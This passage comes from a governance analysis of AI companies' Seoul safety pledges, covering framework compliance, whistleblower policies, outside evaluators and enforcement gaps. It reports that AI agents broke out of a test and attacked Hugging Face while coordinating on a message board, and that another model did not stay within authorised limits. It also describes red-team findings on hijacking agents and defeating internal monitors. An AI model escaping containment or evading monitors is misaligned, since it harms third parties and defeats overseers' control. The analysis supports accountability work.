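OpenAI's position is difficult to defend even if it always intended the rule to be read this way. It admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. It treated uncertainty about hacking as a reason to add safeguards, but accepted imperfect tests of autonomy as a reason to leave them out. OpenAI could reply that the model passed the hacking tests and did not show autonomy on the others. But the framework would protect people better if it required companies to be cautious under both kinds of doubt.

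The Safety Advisory Group interpreted the rule, and its members had a stake in the answer. OpenAI's leaders appoint them, and those leaders wanted to launch the model. Nobody independent of the company had to approve the interpretation first.

The Midas Project based its allegation on California's SB 53, which has required large developers since January 2026 to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Penalties can run into millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law essentially requires only that a company choose its own plan, follow it and not lie about it.

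That is also close to what the accountability pledge calls for, so the same facts would count under paragraph VI, though the complaint Nolan describes does not depend on the Seoul commitments. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI failed to follow its own safeguards, whereas OpenAI's account would mean that it kept the pledge but discovered at launch that its public rule was unclear. The preamble allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. OpenAI arguably did so in the system card, but only on release day, which was too late for anyone to object before the model was in use.

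### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged days later that its models were responsible, according to KQED.

Several US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, citing a Reuters report in which sources said the company had not noticed the attack for a week (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A company cannot warn its board or its government about something it has not noticed, so the promise to assign roles and responsibilities achieves little unless monitoring alerts the people who hold them.

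OpenAI also had no legal duty in California to disclose the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. The attack evidently did not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

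The Seoul commitments do not expressly require incident reports. Paragraph VII pledges transparency about the implementation of safeguards, and a serious containment failure is plainly relevant to that. OpenAI's public statement therefore met the pledge at least in part. But the companies set no deadline for disclosure, so a later and vaguer statement could also have complied with the literal wording.

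Outside experts were more concerned about what OpenAI did next. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on sale, and another was a more capable, unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026), published on 25 July, experts said the models may have reached a category at which OpenAI's policy required a temporary halt in development. OpenAI gave its warning about Astra on 7 August and, according to Axios, announced a two-week pause in part of its training later that month.

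Those experts judged OpenAI by its own framework. The closest Seoul pledge is paragraph IV. Outsiders did not have the test evidence at the time to judge whether OpenAI's chief executive should have applied the company's rule in July.

OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that tougher rules could also protect its lead over competitors. If the law had covered the July attack, the state would not have had to rely on OpenAI's willingness to disclose it.

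### The Medicare portal

OpenAI knew in August 2026 about an incident involving Australia's Medicare portal and told Australia on 10 September, a delay of ten to forty days.

OpenAI may have needed some of that time to find out what had happened. But a government that runs an affected public service has an interest in hearing early, even from a company still unsure of the facts, because it can then make its own checks.

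The Seoul commitments would not have helped Australia much. Like the UK, Australia is not OpenAI's home country, and the signatories did not promise to notify the governments of countries their models had affected. A company could fully comply with paragraph VII by briefing the US government without telling the affected country's government.

### Decisions to hold back

Some internal checks seem to have worked. In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

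OpenAI found a problem before the public had the model and gave up a launch because of it. The signatories described this sort of decision in paragraph IV, although calling it compliance with the Seoul commitments is an inference. The decision is some evidence that the company's tests can change its plans. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would behave under ordinary commercial pressure, because it came after a summer of damaging incidents, when a release would have attracted unusual scrutiny.

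OpenAI's precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex is a smaller example, because hacking tests led the company to apply safeguards it could have argued were unnecessary. The closest parallel at another company to the shelved launch is Anthropic's pause, reported in November, on general releases of new advanced models.

The public record probably understates how often such checks succeed, because anyone can see a late model card, but a team that fixes a model before launch has no reason to announce it. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a failure rate from these cases.

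Withholding a model from release removes only part of its risk. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been released, and the harm came from OpenAI's own testing. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from customers, but the risk from OpenAI's own use of the model depends on how well the company contains it.

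## How employees can report safety concerns

If OpenAI fails to contain an unreleased model, skips a test, or leaves a safeguard switched off, its own staff will probably know first. But the Seoul signatories did not promise to listen to employees who report such problems, or to protect them from being fired for it.

AGORA's copy of the commitments does not contain the words "employee", "staff" or "whistleblower". The nearest promises are in the preamble's list of best practices, where signatories affirmed that they would "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" and invest in "insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights.

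The first of these promises is for outsiders. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a form for reporting security flaws, bug bounty programmes and an email address for users who find a way around a model's safeguards. The second promise is meant to prevent theft by insiders. Guarding the weights is sensible, but the monitoring that catches an engineer copying a model could also catch one copying evidence that a test was skipped.

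The wording of the accountability pledge does not require a channel for employees to report safety concerns. A company could assign every role and fund every team without giving a junior engineer a way to report concerns to anyone above their manager. A critic could object that a framework for "internal accountability" is a poor one if staff cannot report a breach of it.

Anthropic's biological filters had an eleven-month gap that nobody outside the company could have found by reading its documents. A single contractor who noticed the gap and knew whom to tell might have ended it much sooner. But employees can be mistaken about a danger or have a grudge, so a company needs people to investigate reports as well as receive them.

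### OpenAI's exit agreements and the open letter

In May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, OpenAI was criticized for its treatment of departing staff. As Drew recounts in The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, the company had required them to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. A former employee who warned the public about OpenAI's safety practices could lose a large part of their pay. Whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate, and OpenAI has since dropped the requirement.

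Two weeks after the Seoul announcement, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter. They warned that OpenAI and its rivals were building AI with undue risk and too little oversight, according to PBS News Hour's *Current, former employees call for OpenAI transparency*. The employees also called for more openness and stronger protection for whistleblowers, a demand that became known as the "right to warn". The New York Times covered the warnings on 4 June 2024, and Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of the US Congress, later cited its article in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

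The drafters have a partial excuse, since they finished their text before the letter came out. But when the UK government updated its page in February 2025, eight months after the letter, it only added companies.

OpenAI says it opened an anonymous, 24-hour Integrity Line in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. An employee could therefore report a concern anonymously while working there and still risk losing equity for raising the same concern publicly after leaving.

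### What the signatories have set up since

| Signatory | Is there a public whistleblowing policy? | Known route for staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024; revised January 2026 | Managers, HR, the legal team, the board or an anonymous line |
| Anthropic | Yes, since December 2025, but only for breaches of its safety policy | Anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
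| Google | No, but its code of conduct is public | Several channels, with a no-retaliation clause |
| Meta | No, but its code of conduct summarises the policy | An integrity line; a separate AI procedure is in development |
| xAI | No | Government agencies, for imminent threats to public safety |
| Mistral AI | No | The company says it has a policy and an anonymous channel |
| Z.ai | No | None known |

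SaferAI credited Microsoft for its anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute also names Microsoft among the large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems. Some of these companies publish yearly statistics on reports.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, examined it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through an outside firm's software, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. The officer also helps approve releases, so an engineer who reports that a release broke the scaling policy may be reporting to someone who approved it.

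Complaints about the officer go to Anthropic's president. SaferAI had given Anthropic credit for promising to let such complaints reach the board. Both rules can hold if the president sits on the board, but a complaint is a weaker check if it stops with an executive than if it reaches outside directors. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, adding more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something counts as a breach. The Future of Life Institute still gave it 0 out of 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives.

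Anthropic has separate internal rules for violations of law and other misconduct, but has not published them. Its public policy is narrow and could leave out a serious danger that breaks no company rule. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, raised this problem in comments on a draft report that seemed to limit legal protection to reports of company policy breaches. It argued that this limit would "perversely discourage" companies from adopting strong policies, because employees would have fewer breaches to report at a company with fewer rules.

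OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) has a wider scope. The company asks staff to speak up about anything that might break the law or its own policies, or that "could create a serious health or safety risk" to customers, society or OpenAI, so an engineer does not have to find a broken rule before raising a concern about a model.

The 2026 version replaced OpenAI's less detailed *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which directed staff to their manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the earlier policy offered few specific protections. It noted that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, which could cost them large future payouts, and that the legal team handling reports would also have to defend the company against them.

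OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that staff can now also report to a board member or an independent third party. It said its investigators can examine senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. It also said it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives an update within thirty days. These commitments are more precise than those of most of its competitors.

In its answers, OpenAI did not select former employees as people its policy protects, although the 2024 scandal was about people who had left. It also did not select misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public as a concern the policy explicitly covers. When the institute asked about disclosures to outside parties, including journalists, OpenAI chose the answer for full protection but mentioned only government agencies in its accompanying note.

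xAI says that its employees have protections that let them warn government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". The word "imminent" does a lot of work there. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year may not be an imminent threat, and an employee would have to guess how xAI's lawyers would read the term before making the call. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that its internal policy applies only to its own employees, which appears to leave out contractors.

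Z.ai chose "Prefer not to answer" when the Future of Life Institute asked about whistleblowing in 2025, and in 2026 it reported no change.

### The campaign to publish the policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched its Publish Your Policies campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington on 30 July 2025. OpenAI was then the only frontier company with a public whistleblowing policy, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). In AIWI's press release (2025), the group's founder, Karl Koch, argued that publishing these policies helps insiders and the public see "what processes and protections are in place, and where there are gaps".

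AIWI asked for the text of each policy and for evidence that the policy works, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the people who reported were. In *Call on AI Companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the group said that five of the six companies had not met even the first request.

The Information reports that an unnamed company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published its policy that December, and AIWI credited it as the first major AI company to do so without being forced by a scandal or a regulator. AIWI also sent OpenAI an evaluation of its 2024 policy. According to AIWI, OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy, so the 13-page version that followed is weak evidence of the campaign's influence. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their policies.

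No company has yet fully met the second request. Anthropic has come closest by promising to check compliance with its policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews, and it had earlier given METR some informal information about how staff used the channel.

AIWI supports its case with figures from the SEC. About 75% of the people behind successful cases there in 2021 had first reported the problem inside their company, as had the people in 95% of the retaliation cases the regulator documented. The 95% figure doesn't by itself show that internal reporting is riskier. If most whistleblowers start internally, most victims of retaliation will have too, even if the risk is no higher. The gap between the two figures may mean that internal reporting is more dangerous, although they describe different groups of people. Both figures come from finance, and AIWI only expects AI to be similar.

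AIWI also says on its campaign page that it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. If that is right, a well-written policy would change little until the company taught its staff to use it.

### Scores for policies, and what happened to people

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index examines whistleblowing in more detail than any other tracker discussed so far. It covers who can read a company's whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. To assess policy quality, the institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, based mainly on an international standard for whistleblowing systems, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive.

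| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Running and checking the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

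Mistral AI scored 0.5 and Z.ai scored 0. A zero often means that the institute found no information, so a company with a good but unpublished policy loses points.

Companies do best on telling staff where to report concerns and worst on what happens after a report. Anthropic does not commit to acknowledging a report within a week or giving feedback within three months, and it scored 0 on both. None of the companies promises to watch for retaliation, such as a bad performance review, in the year after an investigation closes. None has an outside auditor check its whistleblowing system. Meta scored 2 for system governance because it trains its staff, which no other company was found to do.

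Google's high score warrants caution because the institute relied on the company's survey answers and Google has published no whistleblowing policy. Employees may be able to read the full policy, but the public cannot check Google's answers against it. AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality, so the institute's scores and AIWI's own assessments are not entirely independent.

Meta is the clearest case of a company whose policy looks better than its conduct. The index's reviewers wrote that its record was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement". The agreement binds Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote the memoir *Careless People*. At Meta's request, an emergency arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The US National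 Labor Relations Board had earlier found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal.

A memoir is not a safety report about an AI model, but an engineer deciding whether to speak publicly would probably still take the $50,000 into account. Meta is also writing a procedure for staff to report breaches of its AI safety framework, anonymously if they wish. The reports will all ultimately go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer presumably has a large stake in the launches that staff would be complaining about, and Meta mentions no way for reports to reach the board.

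The other track records are harder to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination, and the index's evidence does not establish whether her opposition played any part. A Google engineer claims the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. In a second Google case on the list, about a manager's sexual misconduct, a judge dismissed all of the employee's claims. The misconduct case and the erotica dispute are weak evidence of how a company would treat someone who reported a dangerous model.

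The index records no whistleblower or retaliation cases at Anthropic, Mistral AI or Z.ai. That could mean that staff have had no reason to complain, that managers handled complaints well, or that nobody dared to complain. The institute recommends an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Such a survey could help to distinguish between these explanations, but the institute's evidence includes none from any of the nine companies.

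### What the law now protects

California's SB 53 contains two of the protections missing from the Seoul text. It forbids retaliation against a covered employee who tells the authorities that a developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel that gives the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation and any action the company has taken. Illinois's SB 315 contains matching clauses.

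SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so employees can report a developer they believe has not done so. For example, an OpenAI engineer who believed the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required could have reported this to the state as a suspected violation. An engineer who wanted to report the Hugging Face attack might have had a weaker case, because the attack fell outside the state's incident rules. They would have needed to argue that it revealed a catastrophic danger.

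The statute also limits covered employees to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson or contractor with the same evidence could not rely on its protections in the same way.

In the EU, the Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report violations of EU law they learn about through their work, and the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool that lets insiders report suspected breaches to its AI Office anonymously. The EU's Code of Practice lists examples of a healthy risk culture, which include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, such as by publishing it on the company's website.

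There is no equivalent US federal law for AI. Federal rules already forbid companies from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but ignoring a voluntary safety framework may not be illegal. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of serious dangers from AI as well as violations of law. It had not passed by the end of 2025.

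China has no regulatory framework for protecting AI safety whistleblowers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Staff at Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI therefore depend mostly on their employers, and Z.ai has no known channel for reporting concerns.

### Whether a summit pledge was the right place

The case for leaving employees out of the Seoul text is fairly good. A voluntary pledge cannot give a dismissed engineer a remedy that the employer has not chosen, which requires a law, or identify who will read a report, which only the company can do. It could even harm an employee who trusted it, spoke up, and then found that no court would enforce it. A detailed promise would also have been hard to write because employment law differs between the signatories' home countries.

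The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which includes such protections. Signatories that oppose these protections in law are in a weak position to argue that they belong there rather than in a pledge.

The signatories had already made promises about their internal affairs, including who holds which role and how much funding they get. They could also have promised to publish their whistleblowing policies by the Paris summit, without affecting any country's employment law. Some evidence suggests this would have worked. Twelve of the twenty signatories eventually published safety frameworks, which they had promised to do by a deadline. By June 2026, only two of the seven signatories in the index had published whistleblowing policies,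 which the commitments did not cover. The comparison is rough because new laws also pushed companies to publish frameworks but have not yet had the same effect on whistleblowing policies.

Under the existing text, Google, Meta and xAI may already be committed to disclosing more than they have. If a company counts its reporting channel as part of its internal accountability framework, the transparency pledge covers that channel. The company would find it hard to claim either of the pledge's exceptions for a document that explains how to contact the compliance department, particularly now that OpenAI and Anthropic have published such documents.

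## The role of outside evaluators and auditors

The signatories pledged to explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether their safety frameworks are adequate, and checking that they follow those frameworks. Since 2025, outsiders have often tested models for risk and have reviewed some of the reasoning behind companies' safety decisions. But no signatory seems to have published an outside audit of whether it followed its own framework.

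### Testing models for risk

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government AI institutes tested its products. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two flaws that, combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, let an attacker take over the computer systems it was using. The attack worked in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

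CAISI's findings were useful but may have come too late to affect the release. OpenAI says the team used its early access to learn how the system worked and attacked the released version later, but according to TMCnet's summary, the team also attacked the system before release.

The UK AI Security Institute looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes, internal policies and versions of the models with some protections removed. They met weekly, and the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Google had been less forthcoming a few months earlier, when it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

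Non-profit evaluators also test models before release, and companies limit what the evaluators can publish. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw text of the model's reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR discloses both facts at the top of the post. In September 2026, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

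Outsiders have also tested the safeguards companies use internally. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI after three weeks of work by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. Such tests fit paragraph I well, since the signatories agreed there that risk assessments should consider how well safeguards work.

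In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". The institute's survey included six questions on outside testing before release, but two of the signatories it graded, xAI and Mistral AI, did not return it. The Seoul commitments do not require companies to answer surveys, but this one gave both companies an easy chance to explain which outsiders, if any, test their models.

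When outside testers find no problems, that is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is hard to learn much from a test about settings other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thinks they are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

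A company that sees an evaluator's questions in advance could train its model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind could not see the evaluator's prompts. Google's researchers expect this secrecy to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators, who may have their own secrets to protect.

### Reviewing whether a framework is adequate

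A proper review of a framework would assess whether its thresholds are in the right place, whether the promised safeguards would be enough, and whether the right people make the decisions. No signatory seems to have commissioned such a review and published the result. Stelling and colleagues assessed many of these points at twelve companies, but as outside critics. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which counts as outside involvement under the pledge but was not an independent review.

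Anthropic has come closest, by letting METR review several of its risk reports. For a 2025 pilot report, METR (2025) received the unredacted text and a critical draft review by Anthropic's own staff, and interviewed key employees. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also judged whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, looking at how much the company had removed and the reasons it gave.

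METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report found one section's argument inadequate, which is the best evidence that these reviews are more than a formality. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR also reviewed two sections of the August report in October and November.

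OpenAI has allowed something similar on a smaller scale. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's risk tests for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with what OpenAI did about them.

These reviews examine a company's argument about particular models, so a company could pass all of them with a weak framework. For example, a reviewer who asks only whether a model has reached Anthropic's narrowed threshold for novel weapons could agree with the company every time without considering whether the old threshold was better.

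Companies have little excuse not to commission a review of the framework itself. The document is public, so a reviewer could judge most of it without seeing a model's weights, customer data or trade secrets.

### Auditing whether a company follows its framework

Only two signatories have made substantial promises about outside review. G42 has promised a yearly external check, and Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review that covers only procedure.

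Two of Anthropic's known failures show how much the difference in scope could matter. A procedural reviewer would probably have caught the late tests of 2024 by comparing two dates, but could easily have missed the gap in the biological filters, because finding it meant testing the filters on every platform. G42's promise is broader as written, but its auditors would need to test systems as well as read records.

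Neither company seems to have published the result of such an audit, though G42's framework was public by March 2025, so at least one yearly check should have taken place by now. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with "commitments for third-party audits", which are not the same as completed audits. The institute told Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up ways of auditing its framework.

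G42 and Anthropic may have had their audits and kept the results private, since promising to hire an auditor did not commit them to publishing the findings. But paragraph VIII requires them to explain how outsiders check their adherence. They could largely do so by publishing the auditor's name, the date and a sentence on what the audit covered, none of which would be useful to an attacker.

Part of the difficulty is that few organisations do this work. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 in the hope of developing it. AVERI's founding paper sets out four levels of assurance that an audit can provide and argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish. Demand for audits should grow, because Illinois will require large developers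 to commission compliance audits from 2028.

### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face within weeks of the event. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

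OpenAI first invited the outside evaluators for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days on its premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used to coordinate. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit, they received a much larger set, covering agents that had used the message board. To check whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other outside evaluators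 who rely on records selected by a company could use the same method.

The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. They found that it often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

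OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, including one OpenAI added, about what the agents did and why. They could not look into whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder reported that METR had called in July for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training produced the agents' motives.

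The report is therefore good evidence about the agents but provides little evidence about whether OpenAI followed its framework. The investigators had access to evidence relevant to whether OpenAI should have halted development in July, but they did not examine that question. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the company also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

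METR and Redwood took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it also commented on the report's tone and emphasis. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their access and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They noted, for example, that OpenAI had removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, so readers know to be careful on those topics.

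### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Later that month, six Seoul signatories, including Google and Meta, agreed in a voluntary accord at the White House to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

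Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic itself requires evaluators to be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it.

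METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted content.

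OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve publication |
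| Anthropic | Faculty | Models' abilities and whether they behave as intended | Narrower access and publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI approves the staff it can talk to |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
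| OpenAI | Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the model | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors could investigate. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff.

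Apollo's rules on contact with staff matter most for employees who want to report problems. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer not on the list who wanted to tell Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test would have to do so with OpenAI involved, which is the problem a confidential channel is meant to solve. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a reasonable protection against rumour, and Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

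OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

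thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's position at Anthropic could in principle cover this, since it can publish findings on the company's practices. It is too early to judge the results at OpenAI, where Apollo's four months will run into 2027.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

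Evaluators need access that only the companies can give, and this affects what they publish even when nobody censors them. METR acknowledges this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which several companies shared non-public information. METR let companies drop out without public notice, set a high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim, explaining that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. This admission is more convincing than critics' suspicions because an evaluator has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

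Funding is less of a problem for METR than for some other evaluators. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, although METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. OpenAI pays some of its other assessors or subsidises their computing costs. Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI says payment never depends on a favourable result, but evaluators could still worry that an unfavourable one would keep them from being invited back.

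None of the twelve frameworks SaferAI scored promised evaluators any freedom to publish, but some contracts now do. Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR publishes, though SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has agreed not to redact Apollo's findings just because they are unfavourable. These terms protect only the evaluators a company has chosen, and only while the agreement lasts.

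The companies have serious reasons for some of the limits. Details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker, and Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other developers. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. To reduce these risks, Anthropic has the METR team work under confidentiality agreements and keeps its work hidden even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

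These reasons justify redacting a method or withholding details of a model's design. They are much weaker reasons for deciding which employees an assessor may talk to, because an assessor who has already signed a confidentiality agreement can keep conversations secret too.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot ask them to leave.

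## Why no body monitors or enforces the pledges

The Seoul commitments have no equivalent of a bank regulator, which can examine a bank and punish it. The companies agreed to demonstrate their good conduct by publishing a document, and the governments that announced the deal did not promise to check it. As far as the public record shows, no British, South Korean or French official has explained why the governments made no such promise.

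No body monitors or enforces the pledges, most likely because the hosts wanted many companies from rival countries to sign quickly and the summits had no permanent staff to follow up. Since 2025, American opposition to international AI rules has made such a body harder to create.

### What the governments set up

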